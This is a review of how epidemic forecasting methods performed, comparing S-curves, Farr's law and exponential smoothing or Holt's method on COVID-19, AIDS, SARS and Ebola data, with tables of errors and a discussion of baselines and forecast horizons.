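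Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, found that IHME's original curve had a median error of 27 days when forecasting the date of peak deaths eight weeks ahead, compared with a median of 30 days across models. Most of the models predicted the peak too early. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, was one of the researchers.

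### Why IHME changed its model

IHME said it lowered its forecast total on 17 April partly because mobile-phone data suggested that people in some states had reduced their contacts earlier than expected. It said it raised the total on 4 May because people were moving around more and 31 states were expected to ease social distancing by 11 May.

Those changes could explain a higher forecast for the summer, but not why the old forecast had already failed. Deaths usually follow infections by several weeks, so lifting restrictions in early May could have had little effect on the 72,050 deaths recorded by 5 May. According to WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington’s Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), IHME gave a more convincing reason in its release notes, which was that the new model estimated longer peaks and slower declines in many places.

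IHME's new model combined curve fitting with a transmission model, so unlike the original, it could forecast a resurgence if contacts increased. On 29 May, IHME replaced the curve-fitting stage with one based on the relationship between cumulative cases and cumulative deaths.

The forecasts remained unstable after IHME switched to the transmission model. Soon after the switch, IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* lowered the forecast for Georgia from 4,913 deaths to 3,596. But IHME no longer had to assume that every wave would decline as quickly as it rose.

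### Farr's law and AIDS

In 1840, the British statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell curve. In 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied this idea, known as Farr's law, to annual AIDS cases in the United States from 1982 to 1987.

Farr's law uses a growth ratio, which is each year's cases divided by the previous year's, and a second ratio, which is each growth ratio divided by the one before it. The second ratio is constant in a bell curve, and Bregman and Langmuir used a value of 0.8647. Their projection rose from 19,333 cases in 1987 to 21,978 in 1988, a growth ratio of 1.137. Multiplying that by 0.8647 gives the next growth ratio, 0.983, and therefore 21,604 cases in 1989. Repeating the calculation gives 18,363 cases in 1990, about 8,600 in 1992 and 921 in 1995.

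"Farr's Law Applied to AIDS Projections" (1990) projected that US AIDS cases would peak in late 1988 and total about 200,000, apart from a low continuing level of new cases. New diagnoses peaked in 1992 at 75,457, almost nine times the projection for that year, according to *HIV Surveillance*, published by the US public health agency CDC. CDC reports about 40,000 new cases a year from 1998 to 2004, not the fall to near zero that the paper projected. By the end of 2008, more than 1.07 million people in the United States had been diagnosed with AIDS.

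Officials broadened the definition of AIDS after the projection, so the later counts aren't fully comparable. But Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, also found that the projection seriously underestimated cases and put the peak too early. He criticised it for leaving out how people became infected and how long they took to develop AIDS. The incubation period is long and varies widely, so a slowdown in diagnoses is a poor guide to how many infected people will become ill later.

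Soon after publication, critics pointed to a survey from the late 1980s that suggested about five times as many people already had HIV as Bregman and Langmuir expected ever to develop AIDS. Without very effective treatment, most of those people were likely to become ill. The six annual counts fitted a bell curve closely, but they contained no information about how many people were infected.

CDC projected future diagnoses from estimates of past infections and the distribution of incubation times. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* reports that CDC's projections were too high at first and came down as those estimates improved. Accounting for incubation didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, but it let forecasters use evidence about people who were infected but not yet ill, which forecasts based on Farr's law didn't use.

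### When a wrong ceiling spoils a short forecast

The next table compares the projected totals with later counts. Hubei's error includes the effect of the new case definition.

| Forecast | Projected total | Later count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubei cases by 24 February 2020 | about 38,000 | about 64,000 | 41% too low |
| Cases in the rest of China by 24 February 2020 | 11,588–13,499 | about 12,900 | 10% too low to 5% too high |
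| US COVID-19 deaths by 4 August 2020 | 60,308 | about 156,000 | 61% too low |
| US AIDS cases over the whole epidemic | about 200,000 | over 1.07 million by 2008 | over 80% too low |

The large errors are all underestimates, whereas nine of the twelve worldwide smoothing forecasts were too high. This fits the two methods' assumptions, since an S-curve assumes that a slowdown means the end is approaching, and an undamped trend does not allow for further slowing. But the IHME and AIDS forecasts are well known partly because they failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often S-curves underestimate a final total.

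A ceiling that is too low makes a ten-day forecast badly wrong only if the count is already close to it. On 28 April, IHME's projected total for US deaths was only about 17,000 above the deaths already reported. At 2,000 deaths a day, the US would reach that total in just over eight days, so even a ten-day forecast had to be too low unless deaths fell quickly. In Hubei, the 15-day forecast allowed for about 10,900 more cases after 9 February. Laboratory-confirmed cases were rising by about 1,900 a day, a rate that would produce that many cases in less than six days. The five-day forecast could therefore be fairly accurate even though the 15-day forecast was probably too low.

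Before publishing, forecasters can calculate whether the case count would reach the ceiling within the forecast period at its current pace. If it would, the forecast depends on an immediate slowdown, and they need evidence for that slowdown beyond the fit of the curve.

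## Comparisons of methods on the same outbreaks

Some outbreaks are easier to forecast than others, so live forecasts of different outbreaks can't show which method is better. Researchers have instead compared methods on the same outbreaks, either by using old data or by organising projects in which many teams forecast the same numbers. Few of these studies directly compare exponential smoothing with an S-curve, but several test the assumptions behind the two methods.

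### Constant growth in 28 countries

Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, fitted simple curves to cumulative COVID-19 cases in 28 countries. They began with the first five days of each country's series, added one day at a time, and used each fit to forecast the total on a fixed final day. Each country therefore had many forecast origins, and the horizon shortened by one day with each new fit.

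They tried an exponential curve with a constant growth rate, a Gompertz curve and two quadratic curves. On a quadratic curve, as in the generalised-growth model with p at 0.5, new cases rise in a straight line and the total has no ceiling. These are the forecasts for Portugal from its first ten days of data:

| Curve | Forecast total | Compared with the actual 23,683 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 million | about 1,400 times too high |
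| Quadratic | 24,957 | 5% too high |
| Simple square (a quadratic with one term fewer) | 20,358 | 14% too low |
| Gompertz | 18,953 | 20% too low |

In 15 of the 28 countries, at least one exponential forecast was more than 10,000 times too high. Quadratic forecasts were never more than 3.3 times too high, and simple square forecasts never more than 2.1 times. Blanco and colleagues called a forecast accurate if it was between half and double the actual total. By that lenient standard, quadratic forecasts were accurate 36 days ahead and exponential forecasts only 15 days ahead.

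The test favoured the quadratic curve, however, because in countries where control measures had slowed the spread, the comparison ended on the last day before the quadratic fit got noticeably worse. This left out the period in which a quadratic forecast would have failed. The choice of end date doesn't explain the failure of the exponential curve, which happened while cases were still rising freely. But fitting a single growth rate to ten days and extending it for weeks is much cruder than exponential smoothing, which re-estimates the rate as new counts arrive.

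The Gompertz curve fitted the early data best, but Blanco and colleagues rejected many of its ceilings as unrealistic. One was the ceiling for China, which was 0.014% of the population, or about 200,000 people. That is more than twice the number of cases China had reported by June 2020, so the ceiling was too high.

### S-curves against each other

Chowell and colleagues tested their sub-epidemic model on Singapore's SARS outbreak, which had two peaks. They scored forecasts of new cases rather than fits to past cases, and averaged the scores over many forecasts. The table gives the interval score, for which lower is better. It is the width of the 95% interval plus, if the actual count falls outside the interval, 40 times the distance from the count to the nearest endpoint. An interval from 2 to 12 scores 10 if the count is 8, and 50 if the count is 13.

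| Model | Average error, 4 days | Average error, 10 days | Interval score, 4 days | Interval score, 10 days | Coverage, 4 days | Coverage, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-epidemic | 3.6 cases | 4.9 cases | 41 | 60 | 76% | 74% |
| Richards | 3.7 cases | 4.8 cases | 79 | 99 | 63% | 59% |
| Logistic | 3.8 cases | 4.8 cases | 60 | 77 | 69% | 68% |

The sub-epidemic model had the best score on every measure four days ahead, but ten days ahead its average error was slightly the largest of the three. The caption to these results, which describes it as best on every measure, is therefore correct only for the four-day forecasts. The model's main advantage was in its intervals, though even those contained only about three quarters of the outcomes instead of 95%. An average over the whole outbreak can also hide a large difference between models on the few days when a second surge begins.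 The comparison didn't include a simple benchmark, so we can't tell whether any of the three curves was better than repeating the latest count.

In *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared S-curves on cumulative cases from seven Chinese provinces and cities. For Shanghai, they fitted each curve to the first 10, 20 and 30 days of a 40-day series and scored it on later days. For the other six places, they fitted each curve once, to the first 15 to 18 days, and scored about three weeks of forecasts. The next table shows Shanghai's root mean square error, which measures the typical error in cases and gives large misses extra weight. The last two columns show the lower end of the 95% range for final outbreak size as a share of the upper end.

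| Curve | Error, 10 days of data | Error, 20 days | Error, 30 days | Smallest/largest final size, 10 days | Smallest/largest final size, 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 120 | 10 | 4.7 | 68% | 96% |
| Gompertz | 25 | 34 | 6.2 | 37% | 92% |
| Richards | 65 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 73% | 92% |
| Generalised logistic | 448 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1% | 85% |

Shanghai's inflection point was on 31 January, two days after the first ten days of data ended. The generalised logistic curve was the worst of the four before that date and the best ten days later, as one would expect if its extra exponent cannot be estimated well until the data show the bend. A narrow range did not indicate accuracy, since after ten days the logistic curve had a much narrower range than the Gompertz curve but almost five times the error.

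In all nine tests by Yang and colleagues, the logistic curve underestimated the final size and the Gompertz curve overestimated it. A plausible reason is that at the inflection point, when new cases peak, the logistic curve predicts a final size of twice the current total, while the Gompertz curve predicts 2.7 times that total. The final size of any wave that peaks between 37% and 50% of that size will therefore fall between the two forecasts, and the peaks that Liyanage and colleagues estimated for mpox, Ebola and COVID-19 were all in that range.

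That makes the pair a useful rough bracket once the inflection point has passed, but it won't hold for every outbreak. Three of the nine tests used the same Shanghai series, and all seven waves ended under similar national controls. When Yang and colleagues tried the bracket on Austria, Malaysia, Norway and South Korea, Malaysia's total rose above the Gompertz forecast, probably because a second wave had begun.

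### Holt's method against four S-curves in Brazil

Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) made the most direct test of the two families in *Short-term forecasting of daily COVID-19 cases in Brazil*. They fitted Holt's method, which extends a straight line, and four S-curves to cumulative cases up to 25 April 2020, then forecast the next eight days, which they had held back. They forecast from only that one date, before the peak, using about two months of national data. The table gives average percentage errors. Those for Holt's method were calculated from the published daily forecasts.

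| Method | Brazil | São Paulo | Minas Gerais | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt | 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Log-normal curve | 9.1 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Gompertz | 10.8 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Richards | 10.8 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Logistic | 17.1 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 18.0 |

Holt's method was the most accurate everywhere. For Brazil, it forecast a total of 100,699 cases by 3 May, and the actual total was 101,147. The error was only about 1% of the roughly 42,800 cases not yet known when the forecast was made, so the cases already known don't explain the accuracy.

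Rio was harder to forecast. Reported cases rose suddenly from 27 April, and seven of the eight totals were above Holt's 95% interval. By 3 May the forecast was 10% too low for the total and about 26% too low for new cases. Martinez and colleagues report that in Rio the method did worse than repeating the last observed total, but by their own figures, repeating that total would have been 39% too low by 3 May, compared with 10% for Holt's method. Their statistic seems to update the benchmark with each new day's count, which would not be available when making an eight-day forecast.

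The test put the S-curves at a disadvantage in two ways. Holt's method starts from the latest total, while a curve fitted to the whole series may already miss that total on the day of the forecast. Meade and Islam's local logistic avoids this problem and would have been a fairer comparison. The S-curves also include a slowdown, which had not yet begun. The Richards and Gompertz errors are almost identical, which suggests that the fitted Richards exponent was close to zero, where the two curves coincide.

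The result covers one week in one country, and the four series overlap because the three states are part of the national total. Martinez and colleagues restrict the result to short horizons and warn that Holt's method predicts peaks poorly.

### Why a close fit proves little

Other comparisons measured only how well each method matched the data used to fit it. In *Modeling of COVID-19 Outbreak Indicators in China Between January and June*, Celik, Ankarali and Pasin (2020) fitted six growth curves and several time-series models to 149 days of cumulative cases and deaths. Sloboda's curve fitted cases best among the growth curves. The best time-series model was ARIMA(0,2,1), which forecasts a straight line much as Holt's method does. They projected both series 30 days ahead from a single origin but did not score the projections. The paper also reports inconsistent projections for deaths, with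 4,639 by 19 July in the abstract and 3,343 to 3,355 in the results section.

Almost any rising curve fits a running total closely, even one that forecasts badly. A straight line fitted to the ten invented totals given at the start, which rise from 20 to 640, has an R² of 0.95, so it accounts for 95% of the variation. Yet it forecasts about 631 for day 11, below the total already reported on day 10. In the 28-country study, the exponential curve had an average R² of 0.957 but overshot by a factor of thousands.

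The fitting errors of the two families are also not comparable. A smoothing model's fitted value for any day starts from the actual total of the day before, so its errors are those of one-day-ahead forecasts, whereas an S-curve has to pass near all 149 totals with one set of parameters. Neither error measures how accurately a model forecasts two weeks ahead. The Chinese series also ended long after the wave had flattened, so every growth curve was fitted to data that already showed the plateau.

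In a Chilean study, Holt's method fitted the case series well but forecast it poorly over four months. In *Which curve provides the best explanation of the growth*, Díaz-Narváez, San-Martín-Roldán and colleagues (2020) found that Holt's method fitted cumulative cases better than a quadratic curve, an exponential curve or simple smoothing. They did not try an S-curve. The median error one day ahead was about 53 cases, while the total rose from under 1,000 to 22,000. From data up to early May, they then projected 174,796 cases by 30 August, with an upper limit of 313,087. Chile passed 400,000 before the end of August. The projection had extended the early May pace of about 1,300 cases a day in a straight line for four months.

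### Straight and exponential trends on the worldwide total

Atchadé, Sokadjo and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Validation Comparison of COVID-19 Forecast Models*, tested ETS(M,M,N) far more often than was possible in the live exercise. Their series of worldwide cumulative cases began on 31 December 2019, and they forecast from 20 origins 14 days apart, the first using 30 days of data and the last using 296. At each origin they compared ETS(M,M,N) with automatic ETS over the following one, two and three weeks.

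Automatic ETS selected an additive trend every time, possibly because the software's default settings excluded multiplicative trends. The comparison is therefore between a straight line and an exponential on the same series. The table gives average percentage errors over the whole forecast period for the first seven origins.

| Forecast origin | Exponential, 1 week | Straight line, 1 week | Exponential, 3 weeks | Straight line, 3 weeks |
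|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 61.1 | 14.0 | 1,241 | 32.6 |
| 12 February | 20.0 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| 26 February | 3.2 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| 11 March | 10.7 | 12.3 | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| 25 March | 2.1 | 9.1 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| 8 April | 2.1 | 1.2 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| 22 April | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 2.3 |

These dates are counted from 31 December. The paper also mentions 21 January as a starting date, but the errors fit the earlier date. Both methods' forecasts were off by about 20% in the week after 12 February, when Hubei's new case definition took effect.

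For forecasts made on 11 March, as the virus began spreading quickly in Europe and the United States, the exponential had smaller errors than the straight line at both one and three weeks. On 8 April, with much of the world in lockdown, its errors were larger at both horizons, and its three-week error was 13 times the straight line's. For forecasts made on 25 March, the exponential's error was less than a quarter of the straight line's at one week but almost 50% larger at three weeks. Growth had not yet slowed when those forecasts began, but it slowed before the three weeks were over.

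Across all 20 origins, the average three-week error was 69% for the exponential trend and 7.5% for the straight-line trend. Nearly all of that gap comes from the 29 January origin. Without it, the exponential trend was slightly better over one week (2.4% compared with 2.9%) and two weeks (4.1% and 4.5%), and slightly worse over three (7.3% and 6.2%). Atchadé and colleagues concluded that the additive (straight-line) trend was best. That conclusion is sound for a forecaster who has to avoid very large errors, but weak as a claim about which trend is usually closer.

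They also concluded that good forecasts need at least 100 days of data. Errors fell below 5% at day 100, but that was 8 April, when growth was slowing and the total had begun to rise by about the same number of cases each day, which suits a straight-line forecast. Holt's method was within 2% for Brazil with far less data, so the length of the series is probably not the main reason the errors fell.

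### Simulated Ebola outbreaks

Organised challenges prevent forecasters from choosing a convenient origin or end date. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* explains that the Ebola Forecasting Challenge used simulated outbreaks because the real epidemic had ended in most places when the challenge began in June 2015. The simulations came from a detailed model of individuals in Liberia. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* describes the four scenarios, which differed in the quality and quantity of their data. Control measures ended the epidemic in three of them, but in the fourth, new cases fell for a while before the outbreak continued out of control.

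Any curve with a ceiling can forecast too few cases in the fourth scenario, because a temporary fall in new cases looks just like the approach to a final total. In the other three scenarios, an undamped growing trend can forecast too many.

In *Using phenomenological models for forecasting the 2015 Ebola challenge*, Pell, Kuang and colleagues (2018) describe entering real-time forecasts from the logistic equation in the challenge. They later compared the equation with the generalised Richards model on short-term forecasts, final size and the reproduction number. They concluded that forecasters should have models that allow for slower-than-exponential early growth. But according to Yang and colleagues, a method that combined models outperformed eight others in the challenge, including the logistic, and models with few parameters did better on short-term weekly forecasts.

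Those two lessons conflict, since allowing for slower growth means adding a parameter. In the Shanghai comparison, the generalised logistic curve's extra exponent ruined its forecast from 10 days of data but improved its forecast from 20. This suggests that a forecaster could start with the simpler curve and switch to the generalised one when there are enough data to support it. There may be no good choice for forecasting final size early on. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* lists forecasting the long-term impact very early among the main difficulties of the real epidemic, and recommends combining models to limit dependence on any one of them.

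### Three simple forecasts in Germany and Poland

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcomes. The German and Polish COVID-19 hub is especially useful here because its organisers added three simple methods of their own. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) scores ten weeks of forecasts from autumn 2020, using rules published in advance. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers twelve more weeks, from January to April 2021.

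One simple method repeats last week's number of new cases. Another uses the last three weeks of data. If new cases rose throughout those weeks or fell throughout them, it extends the latest weekly growth rate, and otherwise it forecasts no change. The remaining method is exponential smoothing with a multiplicative error. The hub's description omits the type of trend.

Repeating last week's new cases makes the cumulative count keep rising in a straight line, so it is equivalent to an additive trend. Extending the growth rate corresponds to a multiplicative trend. The table gives average errors in weekly new cases, and the last column is for the median of the teams' forecasts.

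| Place and period | Weeks ahead | Last week repeated | Growth rate extended | Exponential smoothing | Median of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 1 | 18,475 | 12,016 | 15,383 | 11,534 |
| | 2 | 32,690 | 36,498 | 44,481 | 37,620 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 1 | 28,164 | 18,311 | 22,497 | 14,196 |
| | 2 | 52,890 | 55,060 | 60,079 | 39,829 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 1 | 12,756 | 8,823 | 15,583 | 7,344 |
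| | 2 | 23,785 | 22,858 | 32,306 | 19,296 |
| Poland, early 2021 | 1 | 16,407 | 9,448 | 10,784 | 7,130 |
| | 2 | 32,182 | 29,638 | 30,359 | 23,027 |

Extending the growth rate cut the error one week ahead by 31% to 42% compared with repeating last week's figure. Two weeks ahead, it did 4% to 12% worse than repeating last week's figure in autumn and 4% to 8% better in early 2021. The one-week task was easier than it sounds because teams already knew the first two days of the week they were forecasting.

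Exponential smoothing did worse than the cruder growth rule in all eight rows, probably because the rule drops the trend as soon as a three-week run is broken, while a smoothed trend fades gradually. The smoothing model had wide intervals. In autumn, its 95% intervals for cases two weeks ahead contained 17 of 18 outcomes, while most teams' intervals were too narrow. In early 2021, the smoothing model's intervals contained only 67% of outcomes in Germany and 75% in Poland.

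The best method for forecasting deaths in autumn 2020 depended on whether the epidemic followed a steady trend. In Germany, where deaths rose fairly evenly, forecasts two weeks ahead had an average error of 835 deaths when repeating last week's count, 624 with smoothing and 383 when extending the growth rate. In Poland, where cases peaked in mid-November, repeating last week's count did best over the same weeks, with an average error of 834 deaths, compared with 996 when extending the growth rate and 1,371 with smoothing.

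### Missed turning points

The errors in the German autumn forecasts came largely from two weeks. On 19 October, forecasts for the following month ranged from a return to earlier low levels to exponential growth. Germany then introduced a partial lockdown and new testing rules, and cases levelled off in the first half of November. Many models overshot, as did the median of all teams' forecasts, and models built on growth rates overshot the most. Cases were flat for about half of the study period, so repeating the previous week's count was hard to beat as a forecast.

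Knowing about the lockdown helped but wasn't essential. A forecast based on people's judgement adapted quickly, and so did two models that did not account for control measures. When forecasting two weeks ahead, the judgement-based forecast was still only 7% better than repeating the last week's numbers. In Poland, most models overshot after the peak and recovered within a week.

Forecasters also predicted plateaus that did not occur. After German cases levelled off, several models predicted that deaths would soon do the same, but deaths kept rising into December. Infections were still increasing among the oldest people, who are the most likely to die, and most of the models did not separate cases by age.

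The early 2021 study also found that most models did not anticipate changes in trend well, particularly for cases. The clearest exception was MOCOS-agent1, a simulation of individuals that its developers had tuned to Poland. Its average error for Polish cases two weeks ahead was 15,022, about half that of the growth rule. The model used far more than a series of counts, so its accuracy is little evidence of what better curve-fitting could achieve.

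### How the baseline changes the verdict

How good a method looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) tested ten baselines on forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. Some baselines also changed the ranking of the models. None met all the criteria for a good baseline, and those with well-calibrated intervals did not necessarily forecast well.

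In Brazil, repeating the last cumulative total would have been wrong by about 27% on average, so even the logistic curve, with an error of 17%, beat that forecast. But repeating the total assumes there will be no new cases. A reasonable benchmark assumes that each day brings as many new cases as the day before, which is almost what Holt's method does. None of the four S-curves beats this benchmark. In the German table of two-week-ahead forecasts for autumn 2020, the same assumption also beat exponential smoothing, the growth rule and the median of the teams' forecasts.

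A fair test of a method for early epidemics would compare it with at least two baselines, one that repeats the recent number of new cases and one that extends their growth rate. If the method beats only one, the result may depend mainly on whether the outbreak was growing or flat.

### Borrowing from other outbreaks

A short series can't show how growth will change, so some recent methods use data from other outbreaks. In *Learning from the past*, Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023) compared the latest 28 days of a country's COVID-19 cases with 27,418 earlier stretches from 61 countries and regions. Their forecast is the median of what happened next in the 121 closest matches. As in exponential smoothing, the weight given to each day in the comparison declines geometrically with age, halving about every 15 days.

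The method did well in the European hub, but four weeks of nearly identical data can precede very different outcomes. In May 2022, some of the closest matches for France, Britain and the United States were curves from Romania, Hungary and Italy just before the omicron variant's first wave, which then rose steeply. Morel and colleagues tuned the method on the first two weeks of each forecast because later errors were so large.

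Their library starts 150 days into each country's epidemic and leaves out periods with few cases, so it can't help forecast a new disease. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) replaces the real curves with a library of simulated outbreaks, which forecasters can prepare before a disease appears. Using only the data available on each forecast date, the method was competitive with the models in the COVID-19 hub. It can work only if the library contains an outbreak similar to the new one.

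*Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) tested readiness for a new disease more strictly, by training deep-learning models only on material that existed before 2020 and then forecasting COVID-19 cases. Training on simulated outbreaks worked better than training on real outbreaks of other diseases, and using both worked better still. Forecasting each variant separately and adding up the results also improved accuracy, probably because a total can hide a fast-growing variant, as the global total hid the outbreaks outside China in February 2020.

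These methods assume that new outbreaks will slow, stop or restart about as often as those in the library did, rather than assuming a constant growth rate or a particular S-shape. The library provides evidence of how often these changes happen, which ten daily counts can't.

### Horizon, phase and length

Differences in forecast horizon explain most of the apparent conflicts between these results. If cases grow 20% a day and a forecaster estimates 23%, the forecast is 19% too high after a week, 68% too high after three weeks and 2.7 times the true value after 40 days, even if the true rate never changes. The constant-growth curves in the 28-country study failed at horizons of several weeks, while a multiplicative trend on the worldwide total in March 2020 did well over one week.

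The phase of the epidemic explains much of the remaining difference in results. Holt's method beat the S-curves in Brazil before the peak, and the Chinese curves became reliable after the inflection point. S-curves should therefore have their best chance once a wave's growth has begun to slow. The evidence is also weakest for this stage, because the Chinese comparison that covers it with both families of methods measured only how well they fit the data, and the Brazilian comparison ended too early.

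The forecast of 29 January 2020 had an average error of 61%, even though the epidemic was growing fast and the horizon was only a week, which should have suited an exponential trend. The error was large because the reported total had hardly moved for most of the series' 30 days and then shot up, so the model had only a handful of informative counts to estimate a growth rate from. The straight-line forecast went wrong in a similar way, but its error did not compound.

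Forecasters can't be sure which phase an epidemic is in while it is happening. The German and Polish growth rule is a simple substitute for knowing the phase, since it extends growth only after three weeks of movement in one direction. It did not predict turning points either, and it needs three weekly counts before it can be used. But it limited forecast errors after a turn better than exponential smoothing did.
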